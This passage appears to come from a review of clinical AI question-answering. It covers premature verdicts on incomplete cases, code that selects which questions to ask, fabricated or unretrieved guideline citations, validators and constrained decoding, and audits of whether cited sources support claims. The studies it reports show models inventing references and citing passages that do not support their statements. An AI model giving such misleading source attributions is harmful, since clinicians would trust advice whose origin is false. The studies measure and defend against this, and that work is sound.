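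Averaged over all eight models, accuracy on undeterminable cases rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 56% with step-by-step thinking and 65% with the cautious prompt. Even with the cautious prompt, the models gave an unsupported verdict in about a third of these cases. For GPT-5.2, the prompt's warnings did not improve accuracy beyond what step-by-step thinking achieved.

Watanabe and colleagues also found that the models and prompts with higher accuracy on undeterminable cases tended to have lower accuracy on determinable ones (a correlation of −0.45). Their conclusion that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases needless abstention is too strong, because only two of the eight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on determinable cases with the cautious prompt than with the plain one. The other six stayed level or improved slightly. Each model was also tested on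 only 21 to 32 cases of each type, so a single case can shift a result by 3 to 5 percentage points.

The downside of caution was clearer with images, where a similar instruction made a model refuse many valid ones. A general warning will probably cause some needless abstention, but how much depends on the model and the task.

Giving the model an explicit way to decline may matter more than the wording of the warning. Machcha, Yerra and Gupta (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, report that an explicit option to abstain made medical models abstain more safely, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped little. But the option alone is not enough. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and added the choice "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question. Because abstaining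 was always right, the test can't detect a model that abstains too often.

More reasoning seems to help a good deal. In October, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *When to Stop Asking*, giving models pairs of short cases, one determinable and one not, and asking which was which. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34% of 120 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At its highest reasoning setting, it made two mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 43% to 13%. These results weaken the February paper's claim that such judgments are fundamentally difficult for current models.

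The October study also found a specific source of error. One pair of cases used the CHADS₂ score, on which 2 points mean a high risk of stroke. In the case that could be decided, an 80-year-old with heart failure already had 2 points. The other patient had high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes. This patient's age and any earlier stroke were unknown, so the total could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Stating that the patient was 68 narrowed the total to 1 or 3 but left the decision open.

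Adding a relevant fact like this to the undeterminable case made every model more likely to classify that case as settled. GPT-5.5's error rate without reasoning rose from 34% to 53%, which is worse than chance, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate at its highest reasoning setting rose from 13% to 23%. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length usually made models without reasoning less likely to classify the case as settled. The models apparently treated the number of relevant facts as a sign that they had enough, which the researchers call factor coverage bias.

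Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards judging cases by the amount of information they contain matters when interpreting ClinDet-Bench results. They made the benchmark's incomplete cases by progressively removing information, so the undeterminable ones generally contain fewer facts. A model could do fairly well on them just by detecting how little information it had been given. In a hospital, this bias would do most harm when a long note full of relevant findings lacks the one result that matters.

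The paired cases averaged only 41 tokens, and the prompt implied that the decision could be determined in exactly one case of each pair. Clinicians' questions don't include that hint, so GPT-5.5's near-perfect score does not show that it would recognise an undeterminable decision in a real record. A general instruction to be cautious makes premature verdicts less common but does not solve the problem. A developer would do better to have the model work through the possible values of each missing item. Ordinary code can do this exactly when the decision has explicit rules.

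### Letting code choose the questions

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, describes a system in which a language model reads the note and code does everything else:

1. The model marks each input as present, absent or unknown. It supports every finding it marks as present or absent with an exact quotation.
2. The code runs the quotation check described earlier and marks any input that fails it as unknown.
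3. The code works out every score that is still possible. If they all fall in one category, it reports that category.
4. Otherwise, it asks the clinician about a missing item that could change the category, and recalculates after the answer.

A missing item could change the category if its value would make a difference under at least one combination of values for the other missing items. With 2 HEART points and only troponin missing, the total could be 2 to 4, so the code prompts for troponin. With 0 points, the total cannot exceed 2, so the code doesn't prompt for it.

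Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested the system on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators that included HEART and CURB-65. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out, and Zúñiga selected the cases so that half the notes had too little information to determine the category. Some notes contained traps, such as results from an earlier visit. A program acted as the clinician and answered questions using the hidden facts.

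The table compares this system, which he calls the bounds policy, with three alternatives. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes for every system except the agent, where Claude Opus 5.5 read the note, asked questions and ran the calculator itself. Under-triage means placing a patient in a lower risk category than the true one.

| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Questions that could not matter | Answered too early | Under-triage |
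|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing item | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Bounds policy | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Treating missing items as normal under-triaged about one patient in twelve. The bounds policy almost eliminated this error and asked half as many questions as a system that asked about everything. The size of the benefit depends on how much the notes leave out. In a separate run with perfect reading of the notes, treating missing items as normal gave the correct category 96.4% of the time when 10% of inputs were missing and 82.4% of the time when half were missing.

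Methods with similar overall accuracy can differ in safety. Vera Zúñiga repeated the test with a less reliable simulated clinician, who could not answer 10% of questions and answered 5% wrongly. Treating missing items as normal then gave the correct category in 88.0% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the bounds policy. However, it still under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the bounds policy. The accuracy figures count an abstention as an error, so they favour a method that guesses, like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

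The under-triage figures assume that a patient whose category stays open goes into the highest one still possible. Under this assumption, versions of the bounds policy placed 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category with the unreliable clinician. In an emergency department, that could mean unnecessary tests and longer stays, though it is usually better than sending home someone with a heart attack.

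The agent's results are the main evidence against the need for a separate program. With a reliable clinician, the agent was as accurate as the bounds policy. When the notes were rewritten with typing errors, abbreviations and copied text, the agent scored 99.8% and the bounds policy 98.6%. Much of that gap probably came from how Haiku read the notes, since the bounds policy reached 99.5% when Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, read the same notes. With the unreliable clinician, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases.

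Vera Zúñiga's system always asks the same question when given the same extracted facts, and a clinician can check the calculation. These are better arguments for it than accuracy, and he does not claim that it is more accurate than a capable agent. It also needs only a model that can read a note, whereas the agent calls a large model at every step.

The code is only as reliable as the facts it receives. Haiku marked an undocumented item as absent in about 1 in 45 cases, and the code cannot detect this error, so it cannot prompt the clinician for the missing information. A claim with an invented quotation does less harm here, because the code changes the item to unknown and can then prompt the clinician.

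Vera Zúñiga also ran the system on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculations that treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal. Only 52% of the reports gave enough information to determine the category. The share was 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding a clot in the lung, and 13% for HEART. Treating missing items as normal matched the benchmark's category in 69% of reports overall and 22% of those for HEART.

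The HEART figures are the least certain. Haiku's readings matched the benchmark's annotations on only 73% of HEART inputs, so some apparent gaps may be findings it missed or interpreted differently. In a separate set of 20 HEART reports, Haiku's readings settled the category in 60% and Qwen's in 30%. Case reports are also meant to describe interesting patients, not to record every item of a score, so the 52% may not hold for hospital notes.

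The experiment has a single author, who also chose how to interpret ambiguous scoring rules. The synthetic notes are cleaner than real ones, and a Claude model wrote them, which may have made them easier for Haiku to read. No real clinician answered the questions, and a real one might ignore them or answer several at once. The accuracy figures are probably too high. The danger of treating missing items as normal should carry over best, because it follows from the scoring rules themselves.

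### Decisions without a scoring rule

Most diagnoses have no list of items and no threshold, so code cannot calculate what a missing finding would change, and the model has to choose what to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models almost always detected when a problem lacked information but struggled to identify which missing items determined the answer. On the paper's logic problems, models could reach the right answer once they had those items, so the difficulty was choosing what to ask.

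*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether three models would give a diagnosis, ask for one more finding or refer the case to a clinician. The models were given 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the findings for each of 50 synthetic patients, and the prompt did not state how much remained hidden. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with every finding revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

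Some of Qwen's requests may have been necessary, even though they look needless. Even the full set of findings in the dataset may not point to one diagnosis, and Qwen had no way to determine that it had them all. Without a scoring rule, we cannot independently establish whether it should have stopped asking.

Yang and Wu also compared the findings Qwen asked for with findings picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a finding it had asked for and 57% after a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Its choices did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. A model may therefore be more willing to give a diagnosis after asking a question without being more likely to be right. Developers who measure only how often questions lead to a diagnosis would miss this.

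More data will not settle every case. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues) uses real hospital records from 750 patient cases and allows two "indeterminate" verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. A system that merges the two may keep recommending tests when the clinician needs a colleague's opinion.

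## Limiting citations to retrieved documents

Asking the clinician for missing items gives a system the patient data it needs, but not the guideline. In the overstepping reply to the chest pain question, the model cited the 2025 ACC/AHA guideline on acute coronary syndromes, although the search had returned only passages about atrial fibrillation. A clinician who looked up the guideline would find that it exists and might think this confirms the reply.

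### Four tests of a citation

A citation can pass or fail each of four tests separately. The last column applies them to the guideline in the overstepping reply.

| Test | Question | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a document? | Search a bibliographic database | Passes |
| Retrieval | Did the search return it for this question? | Consult the application's record | Fails |
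| Support | Does the passage state or directly imply the statement? | Read the passage | No passage to read |
| Fitness | Is the document current and right for this patient? | Compare its date and scope with the case | No document to compare |

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, distinguish existence, support and fitness, and argue that the usual list of sources under an answer often establishes only existence. A system that searches its own corpus can also test whether the search returned the cited document. This retrieval test makes a separate existence test largely unnecessary, because the search can only return documents the hospital put in the corpus. It needs no medical judgement or outside database, whereas support and fitness depend on what the passage means.

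### References written from memory

Early versions of ChatGPT made up about half of their references. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and searched for all 115 references in them. Of these, 47% did not exist, 46% existed but contained errors, and 7% were correct. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* counted 51% of 732 references as fabricated across six early studies, including the one by Bhattacharyya and colleagues.

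Newer models still invent references when they have to rely on memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models in March 2026 through their paid web interfaces, with search switched off. They asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injury or disease. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

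| Model | Any error | Completely fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55% | 28% |

The first column includes minor errors, such as a typo in an author's name. The results also varied greatly by topic. All ten of Grok-4's references on raised pressure inside the skull were correct, but nine of its ten on brain monitoring were fabricated. Checking the first list would not have warned a clinician about the second.

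The prompt probably raised these rates, because it required exactly ten references published since 2020, with no option to give fewer. The models answered from parametric knowledge alone, so the rates do not apply to products that search before answering.

References to guideline evidence have similar problems. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 350 queries about 70 orthopaedic guideline recommendations. ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7% of its 2,736 references, but only 49% were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had no reference errors. The most common error, found in 37% of references, was a wrong PMID, the number that identifies an article in PubMed. A PMID is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example.

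These errors make the existence test harder to automate. Software that checked only the PMID would reject many real articles, and software that accepted any working identifier would pass some invented ones. In Seifi and Seyfi's study, three of the 85 fabricated references had an identifier that led to a real publication. A missing identifier was a warning sign but not proof, since 54% of the fabricated references and 14% of the accurate ones had none.

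### Labelling the passages

The simplest way to enforce the citation limit is to tell the model to cite only the passages in the prompt. Seifi and Seyfi told models in their prompt not to fabricate references, but the models still fabricated 28% of their references. Those models had no passages to cite, so the instruction may work better in a system that supplies some. But an instruction alone does not let the application check whether the model followed it.

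To make the model's citations checkable, the application labels each retrieved passage, for example P1 to P5, and tells the model to write the label after any statement that relies on that passage. Code then replaces each label with the document's title, section and year from the application's records. The model never writes a PMID or publication year, so it cannot get one wrong.

A validator compares the labels in the reply with those in the retrieval set. It should not compare them with the whole corpus, because the model could then cite a guideline that the hospital owns but the search did not return. Labels also need to be unique within a conversation. If P2 referred to an asthma passage for the previous question and refers to an atrial fibrillation passage for this one, a citation carried over from the earlier answer would pass the check but point to the wrong passage.

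The following validator checks the labels and then scans the text for guideline names:

```
check(reply, retrieved, guideline_names):
  for each label in reply:
    if label is not in retrieved:
      reject "unknown label"

  for each sentence in reply:
    for each guideline name in sentence:
      if no label in sentence belongs to that guideline:
        reject "guideline named without its passage"

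  replace each label with the title, section and year on file
  release reply
```

In the chest pain case, `retrieved` contains P1 to P5, all about atrial fibrillation. The last sentence of the overstepping reply names the acute coronary guideline but has no label. The first loop can reject a wrong label but cannot detect a missing one, so it accepts the sentence. The second loop finds the guideline's name but no label for that guideline, so it rejects the reply.

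The table shows how the two checks would handle this sentence and four variants of it.

| Sentence in the draft | Label check | Name scan |
|---|---|---|
| "Angiography is recommended within 24 hours (P9)." | Rejects | Passes |
| "The 2025 ACC/AHA guideline on acute coronary syndromes recommends coronary angiography within 24 hours." | Passes | Rejects |
| The same sentence with "(P2)" at the end | Passes | Rejects |
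| "Guidelines recommend angiography within 24 hours." | Passes | Depends on the list |
| "The patient needs angiography within 24 hours." | Passes | Passes |

The "(P2)" at the end makes the sentence appear to have a source, but P2 is about atrial fibrillation. The scan has to compare the whole name to catch this, because a scan that matched only the societies' initials would accept the citation if the hospital's atrial fibrillation guideline also came from the ACC and AHA.

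### Guidelines mentioned without a reference

Models often refer to guidelines this loosely. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put ten questions from parents to five systems and asked for sources each time. Hypospadias is a condition in which a boy's urethra opens on the underside of the penis. Gemini-2.5-Pro fabricated no references, but 85% of its citations mentioned guidelines too vaguely to identify a document. A label check could not have tested those citations. The study used free versions in April 2025, so current rates may differ.

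To catch citations of documents that were not retrieved, the list of names has to include guidelines outside the corpus, because a model can only cite those from memory. Developers can list the main medical societies and their abbreviations, and add general phrases such as "guidelines recommend" and "according to current guidance", but no list will cover every wording.

A broad list also causes false alarms. A scan for the word "guideline" alone would reject the safe reply to the chest pain question, because that reply contains "this answer cites no guideline". A scan could also reject a reply that accurately quotes a sentence from the patient's note, such as "treated according to the ESC guideline" (ESC is the European Society of Cardiology). One solution is to have code write the statement about missing guidelines and exempt quotations it has already found in the note.

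When the validator rejects a draft, the application can send the model the reason and request another. The model can then delete the guideline's name but keep the recommendation, as in the table's last row. The new sentence obeys the citation limit because it claims no source, but the clinician has less information about where the advice came from. To prevent this, developers have to require a source for every clinical claim.

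### Requiring a source for every claim

*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot that limits its citations to retrieved documents. It answers questions from a single document, the American Diabetes Association's 2025 Standards of Care. The developers divided the document into recommendations, tables and narrative text, and gave each piece an identifier. The chatbot uses GPT-4o to choose the relevant section, collects that section's contents with the recommendations first, and writes an answer.

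A validation step then applies three constraints:

1. Every claim must have support in the retrieved text and cite a recommendation or table row. The validator rejects claims without a citation.
2. Any numeric threshold must match the retrieved value exactly.
3. If the section does not contain enough evidence, the chatbot must return a fixed refusal message.

The first constraint would stop the unsourced sentence about angiography. But ClinicBot's validator is a language model, so it can overlook a missing or invalid citation. Ordinary code could check the identifiers and numbers without this risk, leaving the language model to judge whether the cited text supports the claim.

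Nananukul and Kejriwal's example shows what these constraints can miss. A clinician asks about a 45-year-old man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. ClinicBot answers that this indicates prediabetes and cites the retrieved recommendation, which defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 mg/dL. The citation is valid and the threshold matches its source, but 130 is above that range and indicates diabetes if a second test confirms it. Matching numbers as text does not check whether the patient's value falls within the range.

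On 30 questions about diabetes, ClinicBot gave 19 fully correct answers, ten with minor omissions and one wrong answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal count the first two groups as correct and report an accuracy of 96%. They did not measure how many faulty drafts the validator caught, or compare the chatbot with a version without a validator, so it is unclear how much the constraints contributed to the score.

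### Generating only retrieved identifiers

A validator acts after the model has written an invalid citation. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. At each step of generation, code sets the model's probability for every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) ÷ Σ *p*(*u*),

where *t* is an allowed token and the sum covers all allowed tokens *u*. In a field for citations, the allowed values could be P1 to P5 and "none".

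This guarantees a valid label, but the label may not fit the recommendation. Suppose that in the citation field for its angiography recommendation, the model gives a probability of 90% to the acute coronary guideline, 6% to P2, 2% to "none" and 2% to the other four passages together. Code then removes the acute coronary guideline and rescales the remaining 10% to 100%, which raises P2 to 60% and "none" to 20%. The model would most likely cite P2, a passage about atrial fibrillation, for advice about heart attacks.

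The validator has an advantage in this case because it would reject a citation to an acute coronary guideline and record the attempt, whereas the constraint would replace it with an irrelevant citation that looks valid. Leaving out the "none" option would make this problem worse, because the model would have to cite one of the five passages. Even with that option, the system needs to check that the cited passage supports the claim.

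Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, use constrained decoding in AMIE, a research system from Google that holds text consultations with patients. One part of AMIE conducts the conversation, and another, the management agent, plans tests and treatment. The management agent works as follows:

1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient. The search compares them with summaries of 627 guideline documents from NICE and BMJ Best Practice.
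2. The application loads the best matches in full, up to 256,000 tokens. This is about six documents on average.
3. Code builds a template for the plan from the list of retrieved documents. The template fixes the plan's structure and the values that its citation fields can take.
4. The model writes four draft plans and merges them into one.

In an example plan for a patient with a suspected adrenal tumour, the step of measuring blood pressure in both arms is tagged with the identifiers of two guidelines, while the step of reviewing the patient's medicines has none. The option to leave the citation field empty matters because some sensible steps have no guideline supporting them.

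Each identifier points to a whole document, typically 30 to 50 pages long. The citations are limited to retrieved documents, but a clinician who wants to check a recommendation still has to find it in the document. Smaller units would make checking easier, but Palepu and colleagues chose whole documents to keep related sections together and avoid errors from splitting them.

The constraint also covers only the citation fields. The model could still name another guideline in the plan's steps, which are free text, and the part of AMIE that talks to the patient writes its own sentences. So a developer who adopts this design would still need the name scan.

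In a test with 100 simulated patients over three visits, specialists judged that AMIE supported its treatments with explicit guideline references in 98% to 100% of cases, compared with 86% to 88% for primary care doctors. The researchers built every case around guidelines that were in the collection, so the test did not cover a missing guideline, as in the chest pain case. It also did not compare AMIE with an unconstrained version.

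### Selecting text instead of writing it

Labels and constraints restrict which documents a model can cite, but the model still writes the recommendation in its own words. A stricter design has the model choose passages and lets code print them. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tests several versions of this design. In one version, LINES, a model first picks one guideline from an index. Code numbers the guideline's lines, the model returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question, and code prints those lines. An invented dose cannot appear in the answer because the model writes none of the answer's text.

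Another version, called Safety, prompts the model to select the smallest safe set of sentences. The model copies each sentence and labels it as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical information. Both versions used the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Three clinicians who co-wrote the study compared the output of both versions with the original guidelines on 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital.

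| Rating of completeness | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The Safety version left out something important in about one answer in six. When asked about pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, it gave the main treatment but omitted the cardiology follow-up and the stomach-protecting drug that patients should take with the treatment. The instruction to keep the set as small as possible probably caused these omissions. They are hard to notice because every sentence in the answer is accurate.

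LINES had the opposite fault of including too much. This was tolerable with the hospital's own guidelines, which average 73 lines, but not with national guidelines from NICE, which average 881. On the NICE guidelines, the reference answers averaged 28 words, but GPT-5-mini's answers with LINES averaged 441, so a busy clinician might save little time by reading them instead of the guideline.

For long guidelines, starting with a draft from the model's memory often found more of the relevant content. One model call answers the question without any documents, and another replaces the draft with guideline sentences that support or correct it. With GPT-5-mini, this method recovered 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers and used 193 words. The model's parametric knowledge helps find the evidence but should not reach the clinician. The method depends on the model copying sentences accurately,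 so code should check the copies against the guideline, just as it checks quotations from a patient's note.

LINES can return exact wording that is irrelevant to the patient, because its first step requires the model to choose exactly one guideline. For the chest pain patient, it would have to choose the one on atrial fibrillation, and the clinician would receive accurate lines on the wrong subject. Developers would need to let the model choose none. Selecting by line could also separate an instruction from its exception, if "Give aspirin" were on one line and "unless the patient is allergic" on the next.

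Guideline sentences can be awkward to read when printed one after another. In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) try to solve this with a template in Verbatim RAG, a method they developed for answering questions about patient records. One step selects relevant sentences from the record. A language model writes a template with an introduction and placeholders, and code inserts the selected sentences word for word.

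The model's introduction to the quotations can still make a false claim. In the paper's example, it states that a patient had emergency surgery "due to" the items below. One of those items, quoted exactly, reports that his wound was healing well, which cannot be a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce errors. A developer could avoid this by using a few fixed introductions, such as "The guideline contains these passages on the subject".

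The competition they built the system for also limited answers to 75 words. A language model summarised longer answers, so their text was no longer verbatim. Choosing the right text also remains difficult, even when code guarantees that the text is genuine. Human annotators considered 48% of the sentences the system cited essential, and the system found 57% of all the essential sentences.

### References in a tool already in use

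Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether references exist, using OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool that uses retrieval. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, they examined all 4,979 references that the tool returned for 150 standard prompts, about 33 per prompt. They did not confirm any as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

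If the references were independent, this result would put the true fabrication rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. References in the same answer are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger, but chance still cannot explain the difference from the 28% that Seifi and Seyfi found. Retrieval is the most plausible reason for the difference, although the two studies used different systems and questions, and neither isolates the effect of retrieval.

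The audit checked only whether the cited references existed. An auditor would need OpenEvidence's record of what each search returned to check whether the tool had retrieved them. Lotan and colleagues also did not examine whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

A tool can give verifiable references and still give unsafe advice. In the hypospadias study, Kang and colleagues could verify every reference from OpenEvidence. Eight clinical reviewers gave the five systems nine "severe" flags in total, and OpenEvidence received five of them. The nine flags concerned only five answers, so they are weak evidence that OpenEvidence is less safe than the others. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest severity-weighted score for safety problems, although most of its citations were too vague to check.

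## Whether the cited passage supports the statement

Lotan and colleagues could not confirm a single fabricated reference in OpenEvidence's answers, but a model can still cite a real, retrieved document for a claim that the document does not support. Suppose the chest pain patient turns out to have atrial fibrillation, and the clinician asks what dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant, to give. The hospital's corpus covers this question, and the search returns the following passage as P2:

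> Give apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Reduce the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily if the patient has at least two of the following: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more.

The table shows three sentences that a model might write from it. The number check looks for each number in the cited passage.

| Sentence in the draft | Label check | Number check | Does P2 support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
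| "The dose is 5 mg twice daily, or 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of the criteria for a lower dose (P2)." | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| "Patients aged 80 or over should take 2.5 mg twice daily (P2)." | Passes | Passes | No |
| "The dose is 10 mg twice daily (P2)." | Passes | Fails | No |

The second sentence leaves out that the patient must meet another criterion besides age. An 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine would receive half the correct dose and have less protection against a stroke. The number check misses this error because both 80 and 2.5 appear in the passage.

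The 10 mg dose in the third sentence is the one doctors use for the first week of treating a clot in the leg or lung. A model could recall it from training and cite P2 for it, though P2 covers the same drug for a different disease.

### Support and use

A cited passage can support a statement even if the model didn't use the passage, since a model uses a passage only if it affects what the model writes. For example, P2 would support "5 mg twice daily" even if the model wrote that dose from parametric knowledge and added the citation afterwards.

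If a model writes a dose from memory and cites a guideline passage for it, this does no harm while the two agree. If the guideline changes, however, the model may keep writing the old dose and cite the new passage for it. A clinician who had checked several earlier citations and found them correct would have little reason to expect this mismatch.

Checking whether a cited passage supports a statement only requires comparing the two texts, but to test whether the system used the passage, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Chen, Zhang and Cai ran this test in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) on three versions of a medical agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, writes a summary with numbered citations, and answers an examination question.

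All three versions first learned from example searches. Two then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. One earned its reward for correct answers alone, while the other also had to support its claims. For the test, the researchers either removed the retrieved passages or replaced them with passages retrieved for unrelated questions.

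| Training | Accuracy with relevant passages | With irrelevant passages | With no passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward for correct answers and supported claims | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

When the passages were irrelevant, the version rewarded only for correct answers lost about 5 percentage points, while the version also rewarded for support lost about 17. The first version must therefore have answered most questions from memory.

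The figures for relevant passages equal the models' averages on the full benchmarks, so they may come from a larger set of questions than the figures in the other two columns. That would not affect the 11-point gap between the two reward-trained versions when both had irrelevant passages. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from refusals, because the agent had instructions to say when its evidence was insufficient.

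### Citations in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results and cite web pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) collected them in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The Overviews contained 24,060 statements, counting each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. About half (12,175) had citations that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no citation, and 17.8% were headings or conversational text. The remaining 10.9% cited at least one page the researchers could not read, and none of the cited pages they could read supported the statement.

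For each sentence, a classifier called HallOumi estimated the probability that each overlapping section of the cited pages supported it. A sentence passed if any section reached 50%, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. By this measure, the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements. In one failure, an Overview included an instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

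Human coders checked 100 statements and found that HallOumi was too strict. It passed 51 of the 67 statements that the coders considered supported (76.1%) and wrongly passed 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). If *p* is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi passes should therefore be

0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *p* = 0.567, a corrected estimate of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide (45.3% to 68.6%) because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

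The share of supported statements in an Overview had almost no correlation (0.01) with the quality of its answer, which GPT-4.1 scored against criteria that physicians had written for the question. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with sources.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer largely from memory, or may write an answer first and then look for pages that match. In either case, readers could learn little from the citations about where the answer came from. The researchers also mention that the cited pages may be out of date, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

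### Citations of patient records

Models can also cite a patient's record for a claim that the record does not support. Chatrath and colleagues measured this with CliniCARE-Bench, where 16 agent systems searched hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a CT scan. Each system had to cite the records and guidelines behind its answer.

Code checked whether the cited record identifiers, such as those for an admission or a note, appeared in the material the system had retrieved. Depending on the system, 98.5% to 100% did. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the cited evidence supported each clinical claim, and found that it did for 86.9% to 97.1% of claims. Among the claims that failed, three to five times as many could not be confirmed from the evidence as were contradicted by it.

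One case concerned a patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid, so it did not show whether the fluid was infected, but seven of the 16 systems stated that there was no infection. They treated an unknown finding as absent. A report can contain this error even when every record it cites is genuine.

The gap was wider for guidelines. Between 95.4% and 100% of citations pointed to real lines in a real document, but the cited lines supported the claim in only 62.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's citations and 81.4% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. These two systems gave the correct verdict about equally often (66.4% and 66.8%), so a hospital that compared only their verdicts would have missed the difference.

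Some systems supported their claims about patients better than others, which Chatrath and colleagues attribute mainly to the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The best results came from OpenAI's harness, Codex, but it ran only OpenAI models, and the judge was one of the OpenAI models being tested. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the harness from the models' writing styles and the judge's preferences.

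### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These results might suggest that hospital agents cite much better than Google's Overviews, but the studies did not measure the same thing.

| Study | What the citation points to | Claims without a citation | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Web pages | Left out | HallOumi | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Patient records | Counted as unsupported | GPT-5.5 | 86.9–97.1% |
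| Chen and colleagues | Retrieved passages | Counted as unsupported | GPT-5.5 | 68.2–95.3% |

If the first study had counted uncited factual statements as unsupported, its corrected figure would have fallen from 56.7% to about 40%. The result also depends on the judge, since human coders classified 67 of 100 statements as supported and HallOumi classified 54 of the same 100 as supported.

Such figures vary widely across the earlier audits of AI Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues discuss. One audit used the same classifier and found that 67% of statements had support. Another found that only 11% of claims lacked support, but it used simpler, non-medical questions and a general language model as the judge.

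A system can also raise its support rate by claiming less. In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had support for 97.1% of its claims but reported only 76.8% of the findings the cases required. Claude Opus 5 had support for 88.4% and reported 84.3%. A hospital comparing two tools should give both the same questions, use one judge with one rule for uncited claims, and measure what the answers leave out.

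### Checking one claim at a time

An answer about apixaban can give the right standard dose and the wrong exception, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not much help. Atomic fact-checking splits the answer into the smallest statements that make sense on their own and checks each one. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system that works as follows:

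1. GPT-4o answers the question from seven retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, a new search fetches the seven most similar passages, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. GPT-4o also has the original question, so it doesn't reject details about the patient that no guideline could contain.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
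5. It rewrites the answer with the corrected facts.

Searching again in step 3 gave better results than reusing the first seven passages. This makes sense because a detail late in an answer may depend on a part of the guideline that does not resemble the question.

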